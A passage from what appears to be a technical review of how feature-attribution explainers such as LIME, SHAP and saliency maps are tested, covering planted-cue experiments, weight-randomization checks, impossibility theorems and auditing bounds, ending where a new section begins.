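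The best-known test used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Before seeing any explanation, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After LIME highlighted the snowy patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

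The change is large, and here the explanation described the model correctly. But the study had no control group and no good classifier for comparison, so it cannot show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or only make them more suspicious. Snow also suits LIME unusually well because it is visible, it fills whole patches, and nearly half the students had already thought of it.

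### Models with a known formula

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested the sizes of attributions as well as the names of features. They used models that are sums of separate terms, so that the value of each term is its true contribution to the output. One of their examples is

$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

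They generated 2,000 formulas of this kind at random. They also trained additive models and neural networks with the same structure on real data.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, do not take gradients as the right answer because a feature can have a negative slope and a positive contribution. For example, the term $10 - x$ at $x = 2$ has a slope of −1 but adds 8 to the output. A term such as $x_4/x_1$ belongs to two features at once, so they group features that share a term and compare totals. In the formula above, the test checks only whether the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_4$ have the right sum, so an explainer could assign the whole sum to the wrong feature and still pass.

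The table gives the average error on the real data as a cosine distance, which is 0 if the attributions are proportional to the true contributions and 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, are at right angles. The study did not run SHAPR, a conditional version of SHAP, on data with categories.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
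| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit applications | additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| Credit applications | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The test favours SHAP, which scores far better than LIME. In an additive model, the marginal Shapley values of a group of features always add up to the group's terms minus their average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before they compare. An exact calculation would therefore have zero error on every model in the study. SHAP's error grew on the random formulas as the number of features and interactions rose, and this growth must come from shortcuts in the computation, such as trying only some of the possible combinations. SHAPR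 does worse because it spreads credit over correlated features, as in the example of the court-appointed lawyer, while the right answer in this test comes from the formula.

Some of LIME's error is specific to that method and comes from reading a slope as a contribution, which many users also do. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's slope for a feature by the feature's value and treat the product as the contribution. Suppose a term is $x^2$ and $x = 3$. The best straight line near that point is $6x - 9$, so the product is 18, although the term contributes 9. The line's constant, −9, accounts for the difference but isn't assigned to any feature.

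Carmichael and Scheirer also tested more directly whether fidelity is evidence of faithfulness. They added up the contributions in each explanation, treated the total as a prediction, and compared its accuracy with the correctness of the separate contributions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.8 or more for four of the seven combinations of data and model, and between 0.20 and 0.41 for the other three. An accurate total was therefore only weak evidence of correct contributions in some cases, and a user without the formula cannot tell which cases those are.

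### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation that stays the same when random numbers replace those weights cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps this way by randomizing the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, working down from the output, and comparing each map with the original. In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

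Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network to give cleaner pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, because the method multiplies gradients by the input and the input's shape shows through. But the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random.

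Two later papers dispute how much a failure proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute such failures to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map should highlight it for a trained network, and may also highlight it for a random network that responds to any marks. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one group, here the espresso, and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for an untrained one. The evidence is a modest set of example pictures, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

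Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement. The original study used several measures of how alike two maps are, one of them the structural similarity index, or SSIM. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps, it multiplies a term that compares their average values by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

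where the covariance, cov, measures how far the patches vary together, var is the variance within one patch, and $c$ is a constant. If an explainer returns pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. Noise therefore gets an excellent score on a test that rewards change. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they passed.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing some layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer carry the signal past it, so the outputs before and after randomizing that layer still correlate. If the network has barely changed, its explanation should barely change either. When they blurred parts of images, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did. They conclude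 that the scrambling test cannot rank explainers.

Researchers still use the scrambling test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check and reports that one method's ranking of pixels was almost identical after a network's last three feed-forward layers were given new random weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. It also covers LIME and SHAP, which the 2018 study left out. LIME and SHAP both returned a constant map on a fully randomized ResNet-50, whose output no longer depended on the patches. This counts as a pass, but an easy one, because maps built entirely from a model's outputs have to change when those outputs change. Sarpong and Commey call scrambling tests necessary but not sufficient, which seems right for failures on tasks where the maps before and after scrambling should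 differ.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In the husky study, people knew that something might be wrong and looked at pictures that contained snow. A developer checking a medical model may not know what to look for and may have no pictures that contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

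The researchers planted one of three cues in one class of training images: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network placed in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the planted class. A network counted as spurious if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if its answer switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They compared four kinds of saliency map: gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

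When the tag was in the image, the maps of spurious networks highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 on SSIM, a measure of similarity, against a correct map that marks only the tag. But the maps of *normal* networks, which ignore the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a sound model. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods revealed it reliably.

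When the tag isn't in the image, a developer can only compare one map with another. For three of the four methods, the maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays, which is weak on the study's scale. So the maps did differ, but two equally sound networks can also produce different maps, and a viewer can't tell from the maps that a hospital tag caused the difference.

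In the same study, two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some heard in advance that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Without that warning, the median rating for models that did rely on one was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations lowered confidence, but not enough for people to reject the model. With the warning, the median was still 3 for SmoothGrad maps and fell to 2 only for TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user supplies. LIME and SHAP were not part of this study either.

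In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They also found a flaw in the similarity scores. In a toy task with a planted stripe, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while ideal maps scored 1.

Their alternative uses a classifier instead of a human viewer. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier to tell from a single heat map which group a network came from. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 80% of heat maps when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the planted class that did *not* contain the cue, the figures were 84%, 90% and 86%. So a network's reliance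 on a stripe affects its heat maps even for images without one, often in ways people cannot see.

This does not help the developer in the hospital, because someone has to know the cue to train the 200 networks. The images were also simple computer-drawn shapes. But the result shows that part of the failure lies with the reader of a heat map, and a better way of reading one might recover the information it contains.

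### Forcing a model to use the cue

A model may rely on other features besides a planted cue. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) built an early benchmark from images and models for which the relative importance of features was known, and found that some methods assign importance to features that matter little. Zhou and colleagues, including Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, objected that a model may have more than one way to reach the right label in such data, so the benchmark can be wrong about which features the model uses.

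Their solution is to spoil the other ways. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content of the image can then be right at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

of the time. If $r = 0.5$ the content is worthless. They add a cue that matches the new labels, and any model that does clearly better than $p^*$ must be using it.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue as the cue. Seventy of them passed 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution for these networks should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, including LIME, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it placed an average of only 69% of its attribution there. A random map would place 40% there. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks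 than on faint ones, although people most need help finding faint cues.

A watermark that was present was often easier to detect than one whose absence decided the answer. This fits the "no green" network described earlier. Zhou and colleagues count the place where a watermark *could* have been as part of the right answer, so that correct explanations aren't marked wrong when the watermark is absent. They suggest that developers test an explainer on a model that is certain to use a known feature before relying on it to explain the real model.

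The same approach showed that *attention weights*, numbers inside some text models that people often read as a measure of each word's importance, can miss the words a model relies on. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model's accuracy passed 97%, so it had to be using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Models that first select some words and then classify from the selection alone did almost perfectly on this task. But when only half of each review had informative articles, they often also selected uninformative articles from the other half.

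*AttributionLab* (2023) took the idea further with a fully synthetic setting, though according to the paper, such settings may look primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on them. In every study in this group, the more control researchers have over what a model learned, the less it resembles the models people want explained.

### Explanations that lean on the output

The cues so far were ones that the model had learned. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added a cue only after training. They use the term *explanatory inversion* for explanations that rationalise a model's output instead of tracing how the inputs led to it. To provoke it, they gave test inputs an extra feature built from the model's own answer,

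$$\tilde{x} = \psi M(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $M(x)$ is the output, $\psi$ the strength of the link and $\varepsilon$ random noise. In the image task this was a bright pixel in the corner of every picture of a square, and in the text task the word "peach" in most positive sentences. The model never learned to use the feature, so a good explainer should ignore it.

On the tables of numbers, Tan and colleagues compared attributions directly with the true importance of each feature. Across LIME, SHAP and two other methods, the similarity was between 86 and 91 before they added the cue, on a scale where 100 is perfect. It fell by 3.5 to 5.4 points afterwards, a small but real loss.

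Their headline measure moved much more. It combines a score $R$ for reliance on the output with a score $F$ for faithfulness:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}.$$

For a neural network on the numerical data, adding the cue raised this inversion score from 27% to 44% for LIME and from 26% to 42% for SHAP. For TinyBERT, a small language model used to detect the words "apple" and "banana", the score rose from 61% to 71% for SHAP but only from 58.0% to 58.5% for LIME.

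A perfect explanation can have a non-zero inversion score, so the non-zero scores do not establish Tan and colleagues' conclusion that inversion exists in every task they tried. $F$ is the average change in output from removing one feature, weighted by the attributions. For the model $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ with both inputs at 1, the correct attributions are 0.5 and 0.5. Removing either input changes the output by 0.5, so $F = 0.5$ and the inversion score is at least 35%.

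Tan and colleagues state that the added corner pixel does not affect the model's predictions, but a network trained without bright corners may still respond to one. If it does, an explainer that highlights the pixel is correct. Running the network on an image with and without the pixel would show whether it affects that prediction.

Their remedy changes each feature slightly, measures how much its attribution varies while the prediction stays the same, and shrinks the unstable attributions. This lowered the inversion scores, but the added cue still raised them by nearly as much as before. The rise was 1.8 points smaller on average.

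### Known edits to text

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP inside a language model. SHAP assigns credit to features extracted by a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activations into many separate signals, each meant to stand for one thing. The test uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one known edit, so the right answer is that the features changed by the edit should rank above features picked at random.

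SHAP ranked a changed feature above a random one 79% of the time for insertions but only 52% for removals, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A weaker signal in the output does not explain the difference, because the model's readout moved in the expected direction for 77% of removals and 70% of insertions. The difference is probably because a removed word leaves little activity to credit, which is also why heat maps have difficulty with a missing watermark. This is early evidence, based on 100 pairs and an imperfect readout, but it suggests that using internal features instead of words does not by itself solve the problem with absences.

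The table sets out which learned cues the explanations recovered.

| What the model relied on | Explainer | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten separate words | LIME | named over 90% of them | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Snow behind wolves | LIME | 25 of 27 students mentioned it, up from 12 | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| A sum of known terms | SHAP, LIME | SHAP nearly exact on real tables; LIME often far off | Carmichael and Scheirer |
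| A visible hospital tag | four gradient-based maps | highlighted, but also in models that ignored it | Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues |
| A blurred background | four gradient-based maps | not reliably detected | Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues |
| A watermark in one class | five methods, with LIME and SHAP | often clearer when present than when absent | Zhou and colleagues |
| "The" or "a" in reviews | attention weights | missed, barely above chance | Zhou and colleagues |
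| Internal features changed by an edit | SHAP | partly recovered for insertions, missed for removals | *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* |

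## When can an explanation be proved to tell us nothing?

An experiment can show that an explainer failed on the models tested, but a better explainer or a more careful reader might have succeeded. A proof can rule out that possibility for a whole family of explainers. The proofs so far all depend on what the reader wants to infer from the explanation and which models the reader considers possible.

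### Equal attributions, opposite slopes

Suppose SHAP gives a loan applicant's income an attribution of 2, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many kinds of model, the applicant cannot tell from the attribution.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. *Linearity* means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ gets the attribution that $f_j$ would give it alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME's weights need not add up to any particular total. It also doesn't cover the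 plain gradient, which measures the slope at the input directly.

If the model has only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x)$ minus the output at the baseline. The table shows five functions of one feature $t$, each made of two straight pieces that meet at $t = 1$. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Up to $t=1$ | From $t=1$ on | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
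|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $t$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $3t$ | $4-t$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| $2t$ | $2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $2-2t$ | $2t-2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $5-4t$ | $t$ | 5 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The first three rows have the same attribution, but near the input the output rises in one, falls in another and stays flat in the third. In the fourth row the feature gets an attribution of zero, which most readers would take to mean that it hardly matters, but this function has the steepest slope in the table. The first and last functions are identical from 1 onwards, yet their attributions have opposite signs. These are all ordinary functions. Above 0, for example, the second is $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$, a network with two hidden units.

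Every attribution in the table correctly measures how far the output at 2 is from the output at 0. Readers go wrong when they take it as a statement about the slope at 2.

The same construction works with many features. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, linearity and completeness imply that feature $j$'s attribution is $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline distribution. We can give $f_j$ any shape within some distance of $x_j$ and still get any attribution we want by adjusting $f_j$ farther away, as long as some of the baseline distribution lies beyond that distance.

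### No better than a coin

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this construction into a theorem about hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis might be that the model is constant in feature $j$ near the input, and the alternative that it varies significantly there. The user applies a rule to the attributions, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the attribution exceeds 0.1". *Specificity* is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the user rejects it when it is false. Both are guarantees that must hold for every model in the class.

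A user who ignores the explanation and rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Any such coin gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem is that if the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does, then every test based on a complete and linear attribution method satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

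The last step of the proof compares two models with the same attributions, one that is flat near the input and one that varies there, like the third and first functions in the table. The user's rule depends only on the attributions, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both models. The specificity is then at most $1-h$ and the sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1 whatever threshold the user chooses. The argument also works if the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with a feature, which matters for *recourse*, advice to people on how to get a better decision.

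Bilodeau and colleagues also ran such tests on neural networks repeatedly trained to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features and compared the values with how each network behaved near the input. One task was to tell from the attribution whether the output was increasing or decreasing in a feature, for example on wine-quality data. The other was to tell whether the output was flat or varying, for example on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would produce.

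Accuracy was sometimes above 50%, but guessing can achieve that when one answer is more common. If a network's output increases in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "increasing" is right 80% of the time. The tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than this kind of guessing. The results are curves with no overall score, so it is hard to say how small an advantage the experiments could have detected.

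These results are consistent with the near-perfect scores that Carmichael and Scheirer found for SHAP on additive models, because they compared each attribution with the size of a term, while Bilodeau and colleagues compared it with the effect of a small change. Chen and colleagues also got good results from SHAP by replacing an applicant's features with average values, which is often a large change. SHAP is much better suited to questions about replacing a feature with a typical value than to questions about changing it slightly. For questions about slight changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model near the input.

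### What can the recipient rule out?

An attribution that does not reveal the local slope might still reveal something else. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026, first appeared in 2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues asked more generally whether an explanation rules out any behaviour of the model that the prediction alone left open.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Once the recipient knows the prediction at $x_0$, the remaining candidates are

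$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

The explanation narrows these to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the candidates that would also have received the same explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other inputs, and consider every combination of outputs that the candidates could produce on it. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample, there is a positive probability that some combination was possible before the explanation and is impossible after it:

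$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0,$$

where $|_S$ restricts each model to its outputs on the sample.

To count as informative, an explanation only has to exclude some behaviour in one tiny region, even if nobody cares about that region. But excluding a few models is not enough. For example, a decision tree's output is a series of flat steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero excludes trees with a step exactly at $x_0$, but it excludes no outputs on a random sample, because a tree with its step very close to $x_0$ could produce the same ones.

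### Why one gradient can be worthless

For a linear model, no explanation can be more informative than the gradient, because the gradient and the model's value at one point determine its value everywhere. For example, if a linear function of one variable has the value 3 and the slope 1 at $x = 2$, it must be $x + 1$, so its value at 10 is 11.

If the model could be any differentiable function, Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient excludes nothing. Suppose an explainer reports the slope $a$ at $x_0$. Take any candidate $g$ that makes the right prediction there but has a different slope, $s$. Choose a distance $r$ so small that no sample point lies within $r$ of $x_0$. In one dimension, one can then define

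$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + (a-s)(x-x_0)\,b\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{r}\right),$$

where $b$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at 0, never leaves the range from 0 to 1, and equals 0 at distances of 1 or more. The added term is zero at $x_0$, so the prediction stays the same. It changes the slope there by $a - s$, so the slope is now $a$, as reported. And it is zero at every sample point, so all the outputs on the sample stay the same too. Whatever $g$ could do on the sample, a model with the reported gradient can do as well.

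The alteration is never larger than $|a-s|\,r$, which can be made arbitrarily small, so the proof also covers functions that stay very close to a straight line. A model could look perfectly straight on any graph and still have almost any slope at the point being explained.

The construction only works if the slope can change abruptly, because $\tilde g$ has to bend more sharply near $x_0$ as $r$ shrinks. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative for functions with limits on both their slope and how fast it changes. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough. Gradients are also informative for polynomials if the degree and coefficients have known limits, but not otherwise.

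How much the recipient learns depends on the limit on how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope at $x_0$ is 1. If it can change by at most 10 per unit, the output must keep rising for at least 0.1 units. If it can change by up to 10,000 per unit, the output is guaranteed to keep rising for only 0.0001 units. Both explanations are informative by the definition, but the second is useless to an applicant considering a pay rise.

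### Why SHAP can fail on deep trees

SHAP averages over a whole population, so one might expect its values to restrict the model more widely. With two features, the marginal version gives the first one

$$\Phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_0) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

On a plot of the two features against each other, $v(\{1\})$ is the average of the model's outputs along the vertical line through $x_0$, where the first feature has the explained person's exact value. The term $v(\{2\})$ is the average along the horizontal line through $x_0$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average over everybody. SHAP therefore depends only on the outputs on these two lines and on the overall average.

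If both features are continuous, such as exact income and exact blood pressure, a randomly drawn person practically never falls on the cross. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore have a separate tiny box for each person in the sample, with each box avoiding the cross and having any output. Changing outputs elsewhere off the cross can then restore the overall average. The prediction and the SHAP values at $x_0$ stay the same, so the recipient cannot rule out any combination of outputs on the sample. With more features, the cross becomes the set of inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$, and the same argument applies.

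Günther and colleagues prove the same result for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly on such models. An attribution can therefore be perfectly accurate about one person without determining the model's scores for everybody else.

The proof relies on continuous features. If a feature can only be true or false, such as having a prior conviction, a large part of the population may share the explained person's value. Those people lie on the cross, so the tree can't freely change their outputs, and the proof no longer applies.

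Limiting the depth of the tree also makes SHAP informative. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ end points. If the explained person and the sample together reach all $2^K$ of them, each with a different output, no end point is free for adjusting the tree's SHAP values. This requires reaching eight end points at depth 3 and more than a million at depth 20, so at depth 20 the proof establishes a restriction only for an enormous sample, although SHAP is informative in principle.

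Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for a simple model. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal. Their model is constant on each cell of a fixed grid and has an average output of zero. SHAP would be informative about such models if the data covered the whole grid. But when all the data lie on the diagonal, marginal SHAP still uses the model's outputs in cells where the two features differ. Those outputs affect the SHAP values but not the prediction for any real case, so one can choose them to produce any explanation. Frye and colleagues object that marginal SHAP relies on outputs for impossible inputs, and this example proves that such reliance can leave the explanation with no information about the model's behavior on real cases.

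### Rules, counterfactuals and repeated explanations

An anchor with a precision of 95% is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though the model makes the same decision for 95% of the people who satisfy the rule. The exceptions can be anywhere in the region that the rule covers, and they can include every sampled person. A rule with a precision of exactly 100% is informative because it fixes the decision for the whole region. This definition of "informative" is strict, since most people would find a 95% rule useful.

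Counterfactuals also vary in how informative they are. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the bank would have granted the loan at an income of £45,000. If a search program found that income by trial and error, the applicant learns only the decision at that point, because a model that could be any continuous function might refuse the same applicant at £45,100. If £45,000 is provably the *nearest* point at which the decision changes, the applicant also learns that every closer point leads to a refusal, so the explanation is informative. Practical programs use approximate searches, which do not guarantee this. A point found by approximate search is still informative if the bank reports the model's score there and the score can change no faster than a known rate.

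Günther and colleagues extend their negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not help. The same holds for imperfect anchors whose regions do not overlap. If the model class is rich enough, a model can be made to match each explanation by changing it only on an arbitrarily small part of the input space, so the explanations do not constrain it elsewhere.

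*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes SHAP explanations more informative by adding a guarantee that the SHAP value of each feature $j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon_j$ within a stated region around the person. Since SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, the prediction can then change by at most $\sum_j \varepsilon_j$ in that region. With three features and a limit of 0.02 for each, the prediction can change by at most 0.06. But such a guarantee is available only if the model is stable in that region, which somebody has to establish separately.

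### How many cases does an auditor need?

A recipient may also doubt that the explanation came from the model. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications and sends every applicant a letter explaining the decision. An outside auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, wants to check the explanations against the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases this check requires.

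In their framework, an explanation of the decision on $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model $f$ there. The explanation's *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$, such as 10%, and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[\text{local loss at } x \geq \gamma\bigr].$$

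The auditor has a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and cannot submit invented applications. To check one applicant's explanation, the auditor needs other applicants in the sample who fall in the same region. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 applicants will contain, on average, 0.01 others in that region.

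Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. An auditor might hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. They exclude this by constructing models for which about half of the explanations are bad and others for which slightly more than half are, in such a way that a handful of cases per region carries no information about which kind of model the company has. With too few cases, any auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. In the other direction, they describe an audit that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

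$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the errors that the auditor will accept in the tolerance and in the final estimate.

The regions can be very small. In one example, the data lie on three closely spaced concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider any linear rule on a ball around a point on the outer sphere. They prove that either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. That fraction is a ninth in three dimensions but less than one in a billion in 20 dimensions, where no realistic sample would contain a second point in such a ball.

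The spheres are an artificial example, and the paper argues by analogy, without measurements, that explanations of images are just as local. It considers anchors auditable for tables with few features. The framework does not cover SHAP because SHAP values do not come with a region or a rule. The bounds also depend on the auditor having restricted access to the model. An auditor who could query it at chosen points could fill a small region with test cases, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that regulators need auditors with more access.

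Even a successful audit would establish only an explanation's fidelity to the model. For example, the rule about court-appointed lawyers agreed with its model on 95% of defendants, so it would pass an audit with a 10% tolerance if its region were the whole population.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Other proofs concern *global* rankings, which order features by their importance over a whole dataset. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two features so closely correlated that one training run produces a model that relies more on the first, and another produces a model that relies more on the second. They prove that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, which in their paper means that it puts every pair of features in order. A stable and complete ranking must put the same feature first for both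 models, so it is wrong about one of them. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the importance scores of many models and reporting ties. A ranking can still describe one fixed model correctly, so the theorem matters most to people who treat a ranking as a fact about the data. They also wrongly state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

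### Do the proofs apply to real models?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about the worst model in a class. The proof needs only one flat model and one varying model with the same attributions, so a test could be right for 99% of the networks that people train and still have no guarantee. Training may also favour functions that are smoother than many in the class. Their experiments are the best evidence that the problem goes beyond the worst case, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than guessing on networks that were not designed to defeat them.

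Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it lets the recipient exclude some behaviour with certainty. Ordinary reasoning about evidence is less strict. If the model could be any differentiable function, even testing it on a million cases would not exclude any behaviour on the next one. People still rely on such tests because results on randomly drawn cases make some error rates very improbable. An explanation could be similarly useful if most trained models with a positive gradient at a point also rise for some distance beyond it, since a positive gradient would then be evidence that this model does too. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging and exploring data. They are concerned with medical and legal uses, where the recipient needs conclusions that hold for the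 model in question.

Every actual model belongs to some limited class. A finished decision tree, for example, has a depth that one could compute. The negative results apply when the recipient of an explanation does not know the limit, as patients and loan applicants usually do not. Someone with access to the model may be able to tell them, but the limit helps only if it is tight enough to restrict the model at distances that matter to the recipient.

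Günther and colleagues start from an informal conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every point only if it is already simple. They regard their theorems as proving one version of it, for tabular data but not for text or language models. A model can be simple in the sense these theorems use and still be unreadable. For example, a smooth function of 500 features can have tightly limited curvature, so that its gradients are informative, and still be far too complicated for anyone to follow. The conjecture, even if right, would therefore not by itself support Rudin's advice to use readable models from the start. Local explanations may be most useful for models that are smooth but unreadable.

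All of these theorems concern a model's outputs, and claims about its internal representations are harder to support. For positive inputs, the first function in the table needs only one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$, while the second needs two. Both functions have the same attribution at 2, so it cannot distinguish their outputs or their hidden units. Extra assumptions about smoothness or depth might allow a recipient to work out the model's outputs everywhere, but the two XOR networks show that this would still not reveal its representations.

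## Which guarantees exist, and what do they cover?

The impossibility proofs apply only to particular inferences, such as reading a local slope off a SHAP value, so they don't rule out guarantees about other things. Some guarantees cover the explainer's arithmetic, and others cover the model's predictions over a region or a population.

### LIME's weights settle down

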